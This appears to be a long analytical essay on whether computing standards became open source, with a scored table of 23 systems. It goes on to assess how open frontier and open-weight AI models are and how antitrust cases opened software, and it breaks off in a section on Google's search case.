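In his essay *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (30 October 2026), Shreeharsh Kelkar argues that the free software movement set out to give computer users freedom and "freed developers instead". In the early decades, he writes, the users were mostly laboratories and other organizations that did their own programming, so source code was directly useful to them. People have since come to share code for other purposes. Kelkar doesn't consider this a betrayal, and says the world changed around open source.

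Cloud platforms fit his argument well in one respect, because Amazon's engineers can read Linux, change it and build a business on it, while Amazon's customers can't see the changes. The people who use those customers' apps have even less access. The licence disputes were also mainly between companies over who could sell hosted software.

The blogger peteridah, who once worked at the Linux company Red Hat, writes in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that open source helped more widely because it "reduced the cost of trying", so millions of small businesses could experiment before they could afford an expensive contract. Even so, it helped software developers first, and everyone else through the products those developers made.

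Kelkar's claim is too strong about leaving a supplier. A company that rents a hosted PostgreSQL database can move to another host, or run PostgreSQL itself, without rewriting most of its programs. Leaving DynamoDB, a closed database with Amazon's own interface, usually requires rewriting them. The PostgreSQL user can leave because the code is open, even if it never reads that code, but it still needs engineers to carry out the move.

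## What do all the cases show when scored by one rule?

Six of the 23 systems compared below had both an open interface and open code when they became standard. Sixteen of the 23 are the operating systems, databases, internet technologies and cloud platforms already described. Those categories might favour one answer, so the remaining seven come from other categories.

### Seven cases from other categories

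CUDA is the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs) for general calculation, including training AI models. Nvidia released it in 2007, and it was the usual choice for AI work by the mid-2010s. Nvidia documents the commands but keeps most of the code closed, and its licence, the *EULA* (2026), lets programmers develop applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". CUDA is still the only toolkit fully compatible with those chips, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, and Nvidia makes well over 70 percent of AI chip sales.

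VMware sells hypervisors, programs that split one server into several virtual machines. In the second quarter of 2007 it took 86 percent of the revenue from such software on PC-type servers, according to IDC figures in IT World Canada's *Microsoft closing virtualization gap with VMware*. Its code was closed, although Xen, an open hypervisor, had been available since 2003. Datamation credits a rival, Microsoft's Hyper-V, with turning hypervisors into a commodity. Hyper-V was also closed, and it came free with Windows Server 2008.

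In 1996, Sun Microsystems released Java, a programming language with a large library of ready-made functions. By about 2000 it was a standard choice for large business systems. Sun published the specification, but companies had to accept Sun's terms and pass its tests to ship a compatible version. Outsiders could read the source code under a licence that restricted commercial use. Sun released most of the code under the GPL in 2006 and 2007.

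Adobe introduced PDF in 1993 as a format for documents that look the same on any computer, and by about 2000 it was the standard for finished documents. Adobe published the format and let others write software for it, subject to a few conditions. Adobe's free Reader, which most people used, was closed. Adobe alone decided what went into each version until 2008, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took over the format.

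Flash was a closed add-on that played animation, games and video in web pages, and most people had it in their browsers by the early 2000s. Macromedia, and later Adobe, published the file format but did not let anyone use the specification to build a rival player until 2008. Websites moved to open web formats during the 2010s, and Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020.

GCC is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Richard Stallman released it as open code in 1987. By the early 1990s it was the usual compiler for programmers who worked on Unix machines from several manufacturers, and it had displaced the closed compilers those manufacturers supplied. Stallman's Free Software Foundation controlled the official version until 1999, when it handed the work to developers who had started a rival version.

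Git tracks the changes programmers make to shared code. Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005, after the owner of a closed system withdrew the free licence under which Linux developers had been using it. Around 2014 Git overtook Subversion, which was also open source. Many programmers now use Git through GitHub, a closed service owned by Microsoft.

### The scores

A system supports version A of the historical claim if its interface and code were both open on the adoption date. If the code wasn't open, the system supports version B when a fully open implementation later took the lead, whether that was the original or a replacement. It supports version C when the interface was open from the start. A system can support both B and C. "Largely open" counts as open, and "partly open" does not.

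"Open core" in the table means that the leading product combined an open base with closed additions, as Android and Chrome do.

| System | Adoption date | Interface | Implementation | Governance | Years until an open implementation led | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM mainframe systems | Late 1960s | Partly open | Partly open | Closed | Not yet | None |
| Unix | Mid-1980s | Largely open | Partly open | Closed | About 20 | B, C |
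| MS-DOS and Windows | 1980s and 1990s | Partly open | Closed | Closed | Not yet | None |
| Linux on servers | 2003 or later | Open | Open | Partly open | 0 | A |
| Android | About 2011 | Partly open | Partly open | Closed | 0, open core only | None |
| Relational databases | 1986 | Open core of SQL | Closed | Open for SQL, closed for products | Not yet | C |
| TCP/IP | 1983, research networks | Open | Partly open | Closed | About 6 | B, C |
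| Web formats and protocol | 1994 | Open | Open | Partly open | 0 | A |
| Web servers | 1994 | Open | Open | Closed, then open with Apache | 0 | A |
| Mosaic | About 1994 | Open | Partly open | Closed | About 18, open core only | C |
| Navigator, Internet Explorer | About 1995; about 2000 | Partly open | Closed | Closed | 12 to 17, open core only | None |
| Chrome | About 2012 | Largely open | Partly open | Partly open | 0, open core only | C |
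| SSL | About 1996 | Partly open | Partly open | Closed | 4 to 21 | B |
| Amazon's S3 | Early 2010s | Partly open | Closed | Closed | Not yet | None |
| Amazon's cloud as a whole | Early 2010s | Partly open | Closed | Closed | Not yet | None |
| Kubernetes | About 2017 | Open | Open | Open | 0 | A |
| CUDA | Mid-2010s | Partly open | Closed | Closed | Not yet | None |
| VMware | By 2007 | Partly open | Closed | Closed | Not clearly, in companies' own data centres | None |
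| Java | About 2000 | Partly open | Partly open | Closed | 7 or more | B |
| PDF | About 2000 | Largely open | Closed | Closed | Unclear | C |
| Flash | Early 2000s | Partly open | Closed | Closed | About 15, open core only | None |
| GCC | Early 1990s | Open | Open | Closed | 0 | A |
| Git | About 2014 | Open | Open | Partly open | 0 | A |

Six of the 23 systems (26 percent) support version A. Four support version B and six support version C, but Unix and TCP/IP support both, so eight systems support B or C. The remaining nine, the largest group, support none of the three versions. They became standard without an open interface or open code, and no fully open implementation has clearly replaced them.

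The result depends somewhat on how we count Google's mixture of open and closed code. If an open core counts as open, Android and Chrome move to version A, which then has eight systems, or 35 percent. Mosaic, Flash, and the row for Navigator and Internet Explorer would then join version B, because Chrome's open engine eventually took over their functions. Six systems would still fit no version: IBM's, Windows, S3, Amazon's cloud, CUDA and VMware.

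The seven added cases barely change the share supporting version A. Two of the seven support it (29 percent), compared with four of the earlier 16 (25 percent).

Some of the software that was open when it became standard had replaced an earlier standard. Linux and GCC replaced closed systems, and Git replaced another open one. Only the web's formats, web servers and Kubernetes were both open and the first standard of their kind.

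The average waiting time is not a reliable guide to when other closed systems will open. It would include Java and Unix but leave out Windows and relational databases, whose final waiting times are unknown. Windows has been closed for more than 30 years, and closed products still led in relational databases 39 years after the adoption date.

CUDA is the closed system in the table whose position is changing fastest. A developer with a program's source code can legally recompile it for another maker's chips. Someone with only the finished program needs a translation layer, such as the open-source ZLUDA, which runs CUDA programs on AMD chips. Nvidia has prohibited a form of translation in its online licence since 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024). ZLUDA lost its funding in mid-2026, according to Ferreira's *CUDA emulator for AMD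 GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* (2026).

AI may make recompiling much easier. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing for one model working on AMD's MI355X chips, compared with up to 12 months for such work previously. AMD's equivalent of CUDA is mostly open source, so a large move to AMD would turn CUDA into a case of version B. But customers could instead move to another closed system. Autorité de la concurrence (2024), the French competition regulator, named large technology companies' own chips, such as Google's, as the alternative to Nvidia's for building AI models.

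### Counting by formal standards or by products

Only seven of the 23 systems have a formal standard that fits them closely and that users relied on, so most of them can't be reliably dated from the approval of a standard, which is the method some people use.

| System | Adoption date | Formal standard | What the later or earlier date changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix | Mid-1980s | 1988 (POSIX) | A committee controls the interface |
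| Relational databases | 1986 | 1986 (SQL) | Nothing |
| TCP/IP | 1983 | 1983 (US military standard) | Nothing |
| Web formats | 1994 | 1995 (HTML 2.0) | A standards body controls the format |
| SSL | About 1996 | 1999 (TLS) | A standards body controls the protocol, and the interface counts as open |
| PDF | About 2000 | 2008 (ISO 32000) | A standards body controls the format |
| GCC | Early 1990s | 1989 (the C language) | GCC is open but not yet widely used |

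On these dates, two of the seven systems (29 percent) had open code, which is close to the original result. All seven (100 percent) had an open interface, compared with 12 of all 23 systems (52 percent) by adoption date. An open interface is almost guaranteed here because standards bodies publish what they approve. SSL's score changes because programmers could implement TLS without the patented RSA method, although most sites still used RSA. The rest of the change comes from leaving out systems that have no formal standard of this kind. These include all nine that fit no version, so someone who starts from formal standards will never come across those nine.

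Counting products has the opposite effect. If a case counts as open only when the leading product came with open code, regardless of its interface, the open share falls from 12 of 23 (52 percent) to 5 of 22 (23 percent). The five are Linux, the web servers, Kubernetes, GCC and Git. The total drops by one because the web's formats leave the list, since people used them through browsers and servers that have their own rows.

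The same history therefore gives 100 percent to someone who counts formally standardized interfaces and 23 percent to someone who counts products.

### Why the past looks more open than it was

People who list the foundations of computing usually start from what is still in use, so they forget closed systems that were later replaced. Flash, Mosaic, Navigator and Internet Explorer (counted as one case), and AT&T's Unix are mostly gone, and none of them supports version A. Leaving them out raises version A's share from 6 of 23 (26 percent) to 6 of 19 (32 percent).

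The table has the same bias. IBM's SNA, DECnet and Novell's IPX each dominated some kind of office network before TCP/IP arrived, but none has its own row. Adding all three as closed systems would lower the share to 6 of 26, or 23 percent. Forgotten open projects, such as the cloud system Eucalyptus, don't affect these counts because they never became standard, but they would matter a great deal in estimating how often open projects succeed.

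A second bias comes from reading today's figures back into the past. Lifshitz-Assaf and Nagle (2021) wrote that much of the technology people rely on every day runs on open-source software, citing Linux, Kubernetes, and the web servers Apache and Nginx, which they said ran over 60 percent of websites. These examples have different histories. Web servers were open from the start, Linux displaced closed systems, and Kubernetes often runs on closed clouds.

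The share of codebases that contain open-source software, such as the 96 percent in The Decoder's *Study*, is misleading in the same way. A bank's payment system written for Oracle in 1995 would count towards that figure once a programmer added one open-source component, even if the bank still depended on Oracle.

### What the $8.8 trillion estimate measures

"The Value of Open Source Software" (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) gives the most famous estimate of open source's importance, valuing it at $8.8 trillion to the firms that use it. Open source is hard to value because it is usually free and people can copy it without telling anyone. In GW OSPO's *Frank Nagle* (2025), Nagle said of the quantity, "we have no idea."

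According to The Stack, the researchers used a census of open-source code in companies' products and scans of nearly nine million websites. They counted the lines of code in each package and used a standard formula to estimate the labour needed to rewrite it. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. The $8.8 trillion figure assumes that every firm separately rewrites each package it uses, so it counts the same code about 2,100 times on average.

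Firms spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, which is the basis for the paper's claim that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that firms could buy software instead of writing it. An appendix to *The Value of Open Source Software* considers a world in which one firm rewrites each package and sells it, and arrives at only $177 million. That seems too low, since it is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the code once. But Whitacre is right that firms would buy software. Before open-source databases were available, most companies that needed a database bought one from Oracle, IBM or another vendor.

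*The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the value to users, depending on the assumptions. The method understates this value because it leaves out operating systems and because counting lines of code ignores maintenance and non-technical work, according to *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024).

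Even the lower estimates are good evidence that firms around 2020 used a great deal of open code that they would have struggled to replace. The estimates don't show when that code became open, because a package that was open from its first day adds to the total in the same way as one that its owner opened after ten years. Firms also spent $3.4 trillion on software in the same year, which shows that heavy use of open code can coexist with a huge market for paid software.

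### The limits of 23 cases

A single exception, such as Windows, refutes a universal claim, but the 26 percent is not the probability that the next important system will be open, because nobody drew these cases at random from a complete list. Adding ten popular programming languages would probably raise the share, and adding ten business applications would lower it. The cases also overlap. Treating the three browser rows as one case and the two Amazon rows as another leaves 20 cases, of which six (30 percent) support version A. Even those aren't independent, since Torvalds started both Linux and Git, and Linux developers relied on GCC.

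The table also cannot show that openness caused any system to succeed. All six systems that support version A were free of charge, which could explain much of their appeal. Internet Explorer, Adobe's Reader and the Flash player were free too, and they became standard with closed code.

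## How open are frontier foundation models by the same rule?

Under the rule applied to the 23 systems, the leading AI models of December 2026 have closed implementations, and the best open-weight models are only partly open. Both kinds accept requests in much the same published format. No model has yet become a standard the way Windows or SQL did, so any scores are provisional.

### What weights, code and data allow

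A developer can release a model's weights, training code, training data, or any combination of these. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains what each allows.

Someone who has a model's weights can choose who hosts it and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data. A hospital could fine-tune a model on its records without sending them to the developer. But the hospital couldn't tell from the weights alone what data the developer trained the model on, or why it gives a particular answer.

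Training code and data fill much of that gap. With both, and enough computing power, an outsider can retrain the model with something changed and see the effect. Researchers did this kind of work with Olmo after the research institute Ai2 released the model's full training data and intermediate versions. They added new information to the data and tracked how the model memorized or forgot it.

The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover data the developer can't share and list where people can get the rest, including data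 sold for a fee.

The definition doesn't require developers to publish the training data itself. All Things Open gives two reasons: such a requirement could force developers to break copyright law, and it would rule out any model trained on private data such as medical records. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) report in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that this omission has drawn a lot of criticism. They also point out that even complete openness would not let most people reproduce a highly capable model, because few organizations have the resources.

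Frontier developers don't meet even the weaker requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Fully open models exist, including Olmo and a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers, but they are well behind the frontier. In practice, the term's meaning has changed. According to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), "open source" in AI refers mainly to open weights.

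"Partly open" is the fair score for an open-weight model with a permissive licence. People can run, change and redistribute it, which makes it much more open than Adobe's free Reader ever was. But nobody can read its weights the way a programmer reads Linux's source code, and the materials that would explain them are missing.

Licences used to be a bigger obstacle. Zuckerberg compared Meta's Llama models to Linux, but the Llama 4 licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse "in its sole discretion", as The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* notes. The clause affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors, but an open-source licence may not discriminate even against them.

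Many newer models have more generous terms. More than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licences, according to figures from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's data have a licence that the organisation has approved for software. A more permissive licence doesn't give users the training code or data.

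### Why outsiders rarely improve a model

Linux and Apache got better partly because strangers sent in corrections. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, tested whether open models attract the same kind of help. They compared about 1.43 million software projects on GitHub, the largest site for shared code, with 1.44 million models on Hugging Face. They excluded projects created before 2016 and known bots, then counted commits (saved changes) and discussions. For the 10,000 most popular projects on each site, they mapped who worked with whom and sorted the discussions by topic. They also interviewed ten people who had worked on both software and models.

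| | Open software | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per project, mean | 1,464 | 10.7 |
| Commits per project, median | 24 | 2 |
| Discussions per project, mean | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| Most common topic | Bug reports (42.7%) | Problems using the model (40.0%) |
| Second most common topic | Suggestions (28.2%) | Performance evaluations (22.3%) |

The median software project has 12 times as many commits. Ye and Zhou describe the difference in activity as more than 100-fold, which is true of the means, but a few enormous projects raise the mean for software.

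About 80 percent of the people who committed changes to models published by organizations belonged to the publishing organization, and 19 percent were Hugging Face staff, which leaves 1 percent for everyone else. An earlier study that Ye and Zhou cite found that outsiders made 57 percent of the commits in company-owned software projects. One figure counts people and the other counts commits, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Outsiders do discuss the models, and only 9 percent of the participants in discussions belonged to the publisher.

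The interviewees gave several reasons. A programmer can correct one function in Linux, and the maintainers can see exactly which lines changed, but weights have no lines to compare. Separate teams can't divide up a model's layers as they could the parts of a program, because the layers depend too closely on one another. Training is hard to repeat exactly, so outsiders struggle to show that a change helped. Training is also expensive, and one interviewee's company had invested over $500 million in the previous year, 70 percent of it in computing.

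Part of the difference comes from how people use the two websites. People write software on GitHub but mostly upload finished models to Hugging Face, so the study misses work that happened elsewhere. It also leaves out pull requests, the usual way for an outsider to propose a change to software, because people hardly use them on Hugging Face.

People build on open models, but mostly in separate copies. More than 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn figures. Techniques exist for merging these variants, which one interviewee called attempts to imitate the modularity of software. But Alibaba still decides what goes into the next Qwen and whether to release it. Governance therefore scores as closed for the leading open-weight models, as it does for the closed ones. When development of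 NCSA's web server stalled, its users combined their patches into Apache. If development of an open model stalled, its users could keep fine-tuning it, but they would need a great deal of money to train its successor.

### Request formats

A program that uses a hosted model sends a request over HTTP with the model's name and the messages so far, and receives the model's reply. The most widely copied format is OpenAI's Chat Completions, which dates from 2023. Google and DeepSeek accept it alongside other formats, as does most of the free software for running open-weight models. A developer can often change suppliers by editing the web address, the access key and the model's name. Anthropic has its own format, which several Chinese suppliers also accept so that their models work in Anthropic's coding tool.

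OpenAI controls one of these formats and Anthropic the other. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a newer format, Responses, and began recommending it for new projects, which left the imitators to decide whether to follow. This is much like Amazon's position with S3. But OpenAI has also published a machine-readable description of its interface under a permissive licence, which is more formal permission than Amazon gave. "Largely open" seems right for the basic format, with closed governance. (The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, is a separate interface.)

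Suppliers also add their own features, as database vendors did with SQL, and a program that depends on those features is harder to move. Two models will also answer the same request differently, whereas databases that hold the same records should return the same rows for a simple standard query. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model therefore has to test them all again on another, even if the format is identical.

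### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open-weight models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

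Mozilla's September edition uses a different method and estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, which takes 4.4 months at that rate.

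In the same data, open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Other evidence gives little support to that forecast. Epoch estimated the average lag at around three months in October 2025, and its estimate had grown slightly by the following May.

The four-month figure still looks about right for the releases of late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a single index on 3 December. When the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind. Hugging Face's autumn report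 puts the lag at two to five months.

The 64-day lag is the best case for open models, because the lag is shortest on the day an open model is released and then grows until the next release. All these comparisons also use only public models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October and, in September, about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for cyber skills in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). But Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a blind vote on code for websites. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5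 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable's work would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

### Who uses open models

Open models have about 20 percent of usage, measured in tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), and 4 percent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative takes both figures from Mozilla's first report, published in July 2026. But Mozilla put the usage share at "roughly a third" when it announced the report, so the 20 percent figure is uncertain. Price explains most of the difference between the usage and revenue shares. Both figures would hold if open-model tokens sold for about a sixth of the price of closed-model tokens.

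Carey explains in *Mozilla Report* that Mozilla's analysis used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many suppliers' models through one account. Open models have grown quickly there since the summer. Their share of tokens rose from 26.8 to 71.7 percent in a year, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries of a Hugging Face post. That is a weak source, but the direction fits other evidence. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* ranked a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. The highest closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, was fourth. On a similar service from Vercel, open models processed 56 percent of tokens in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

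The 20 percent figure is therefore out of date for OpenRouter, but 72 percent would be a poor estimate for AI as a whole. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. They also leave out a bank that runs open weights on its own machines, which adds nothing to any model supplier's revenue either.

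Measuring by downloads gives yet another ranking. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found in April that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both American, had 17 to 20 times the adoption expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the measurements "incredibly imprecise". The 4 percent revenue share is also from the summer and could have changed since.

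### Is any model a standard?

No AI model dominates among developers as Windows did on desktop computers in 2000. In a survey for Mozilla, 50 percent of respondents used both open and closed models, 29 percent only open ones and 21 percent only closed ones. Google led OpenRouter's weekly count of requests for 51 weeks, then lost first place to DeepSeek on 3 August.

Many companies also use several models at once. According to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, analysts at the bank UBS reported in June that customers were sending simple tasks to cheap models and keeping the most expensive ones for hard problems. A company that ran its business on Oracle could not have divided its queries this way.

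Switching still takes some work and money, and developers on OpenRouter probably find it easiest. Mozilla's survey found that open models reach production, meaning everyday use in a real product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common obstacles were the cost of hardware and computing (27 percent) and worries about security, privacy or compliance (26 percent). Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. As with OpenStack, customers get free access to the technology but still face a lot of work and expense.

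Qwen comes closest to being a standard among open models. In the summer it had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models together, according to Constellation Research. Someone who has fine-tuned Qwen would have to repeat that work to switch to another model, but programs that send requests to the fine-tuned model would need little change. This lock-in is much weaker than that of Windows or Oracle.

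What most developers do have in common is the request format. If the adoption date is about now, as LeCun's remark that AI has already become a platform suggests, the scores look like this:

| Models | Interface | Implementation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Largely open basic format, private additions | Closed | Closed |
| Leading open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro | Largely open basic format, private additions | Partly open: weights, usually without the data recipe | Closed |
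| Fully open models, such as Olmo | Largely open | Open | Closed |

The first row resembles relational databases in 1986, when customers bought closed products that shared an open language, so version C is the closest fit for now. The four-month lag in AI is the time open models take to match a closed model's earlier score, so it cannot be compared directly with the decades that open databases needed to take the lead. No open-weight model led the general rankings in early December. But open-weight models already account for most of the traffic among developers who buy through OpenRouter, so an analyst who defined the category that narrowly would score the leading product "partly open".

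## Did antitrust open software, and could it open AI models?

Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, limits what a dominant company may do to keep rivals out. It helped open several of the systems described above, but mostly by opening patents, interfaces and markets. No court or regulator in the cases below made a company publish the source code of its leading product.

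Authorities have begun to apply competition law to AI, but so far mainly to how chatbots reach users and what search data chatbots can use. They have not ordered any company to release a model.

### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the US government sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing company, Western Electric. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the government gave up that aim. The Defense Department depended on Bell Labs and lobbied to keep AT&T whole. In 1954 AT&T proposed patent licensing as a concession it could accept. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce.

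The decree had two main terms:

- AT&T had to license its existing patents, 7,820 of them, without royalties to almost anyone who applied. It could charge a reasonable fee for later patents.
- AT&T could not enter any business other than telecommunications.

The second term mattered more for Unix, which Bell Labs began 13 years later. When outsiders started asking for Unix in the 1970s, AT&T's lawyers decided the decree barred the company from building a business on it, according to EFF, a digital rights group. AT&T therefore had little reason to pay for salespeople or customer support. It licensed the source code as is, and cheaply to universities. The royalty-free patents mattered much less because they were all older than Unix, and AT&T protected the code mainly through secrecy and copyright.

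It is hard to know whether AT&T would have tolerated the sharing of Unix code without the decree. EFF believes it never would have, but IBM was free to sell software in those years and still gave its customers source code. AT&T might have shared Unix for a while without the decree too. The decree probably made the sharing last longer, since AT&T couldn't easily change its mind when Unix turned out to be valuable.

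### What the free patents achieved

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the patent licences led to more inventions. They measured follow-on innovation by citations, because inventors who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it in their own patents even when they no longer had to pay for it. They compared each Bell patent with patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. The comparison covered 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 controls.

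The two groups received about the same number of citations each year until 1954. The Bell patents began to receive more in 1955, when companies could already have known that free licences were coming. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent 17 percent more often than they would have without the decree. Small, young companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, and everyone else by about 6 percent.

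A general boom in Bell's fields of research is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. Four large companies gained nothing from the decree because they already had patent agreements with Bell, and they did not cite Bell's patents any more after the decree than before.

The gains came only outside telecommunications, so the decree failed in the market that the government had sued over. In the journal version of the paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. A start-up could use the transistor patents to make hearing aids and sell them to anyone, but a start-up that made telephones had almost nobody to sell to, because AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones.

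Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The study is also about patents on physical inventions, so we can't use the 17 percent figure to predict the effects of free software or free AI models. The difference between markets is more useful, since access to a technology did little for newcomers where its owner also controlled the customers.

### The break-up and Unix

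The government sued AT&T again in 1974 and settled in 1982. When the settlement took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and became free to enter the computer business. AT&T was promoting a supported version of Unix, System V, in 1983 and launched its own Unix computers in 1984, which contradicts EFF's statement that AT&T "never marketed Unix".

The terms got worse for users as licence fees kept rising. AT&T's Unix subsidiary later sued over Berkeley's version, and it would have had less reason to sue if it hadn't been selling Unix itself.

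The break-up doesn't explain all of this, because AT&T began tightening its university licences about three years before the settlement. It seems to have wanted tighter control as soon as it saw what Unix was worth, and the break-up let it impose that control fully. Antitrust had kept Unix cheap by keeping AT&T out of computing, until a later antitrust settlement removed the restriction.

### IBM

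The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969. That June, IBM announced that it would "unbundle" its products, charging separately for much of the software and many of the services it had included in the price of a computer. Independent software companies, which had found it hard to compete with programs that seemed free, could then compete on price. The lawsuit was probably only part of the cause, because the cost of writing software was rising fast, which gave IBM its own reason to charge for it. The government dropped the case in 1982.

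Unbundling opened a market for software, but it may also have contributed to IBM's decision to start withholding source code in 1983. Once IBM was selling programs as products, it had a reason to protect them from copying.

In Europe, makers of equipment that plugged into IBM's mainframes complained that IBM told them about new interfaces too late. The European Commission brought formal charges in 1980, and IBM settled in August 1984 with a binding undertaking to give competitors the interface information for new System/370 mainframe products within four months of announcing them. IBM also agreed to sell the machines in Europe without most of their memory, so that customers could buy memory elsewhere. IBM was opening its interfaces at about the same time as it was closing its code, some 15 years after its systems became standard.

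### Microsoft and Samba

The US government and 20 states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, in particular against Netscape's browser. A judge ordered Microsoft to be broken up in 2000. In 2001, an appeals court upheld much of the finding against Microsoft but threw out the break-up, and the government settled.

The final judgment of November 2002 stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted competing software. It also made Microsoft disclose certain Windows interfaces and license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with Microsoft's server software. Microsoft could charge royalties for the protocols, which suited large companies better than open-source projects, because those projects cannot count copies of their software and earn no income from them.

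The European case was more useful to open-source developers. Samba is an open-source program that lets Linux and Unix computers share files and printers with Windows PCs. Its developers began in the early 1990s by recording the messages Microsoft's software sent over a network and working out what they meant. This became much harder as Microsoft made its protocols more complicated, especially with Active Directory, the system that large offices use to manage users and passwords.

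In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give competing makers of office servers complete and accurate protocol documentation. Microsoft appealed and argued about the price and quality of the documents for more than three years. It lost the appeal in September 2007 and agreed in October to provide the documents for a one-time fee of €10,000, with no royalties for those who didn't need a patent licence.

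A nonprofit representing free software developers paid the €10,000 that December and passed the documents to the Samba team. The developers had to keep the documents confidential but could publish the code they wrote from them. Microsoft also had to list the patents it thought relevant, so the team could avoid them. Two months later Microsoft published tens of thousands of pages of protocol documentation on its website. Samba released a version that could run an Active Directory network in December 2012.

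The Samba agreement came nine years after Sun Microsystems' original complaint to the Commission, and the developers needed another five years to finish the work. Microsoft's fines in the case totaled nearly €1.7 billion before a court reduced one of them, but Windows itself stayed closed.

| Case | What opened | Date | Time after dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T decree | Patents, and indirectly the Unix code for licensees | 1956; Unix from the 1970s | Decades for telephones; before Unix became standard |
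| IBM unbundling | The market for software on IBM machines | 1969 | Around the time IBM's mainframe systems became standard |
| IBM undertaking | Interfaces | 1984 | About 15 years |
| Microsoft, United States | Interfaces, partly for a fee | 2002 | About 10 years |
| Microsoft, European Union | Interfaces, on terms Samba could accept | 2007 | About 15 years |

AT&T's Unix is the only case in the table in which outsiders got source code. They got it because of a rule about which businesses AT&T could enter, and nobody designed that rule with software in mind.

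### Google's search case and AI

The most important American antitrust decision for AI so far was about search engines. In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default. Judge Amit Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment in December.

Google argued that generative AI was outside the markets in the case. Mehta disagreed, because people increasingly ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that the remedies also had to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to AI.

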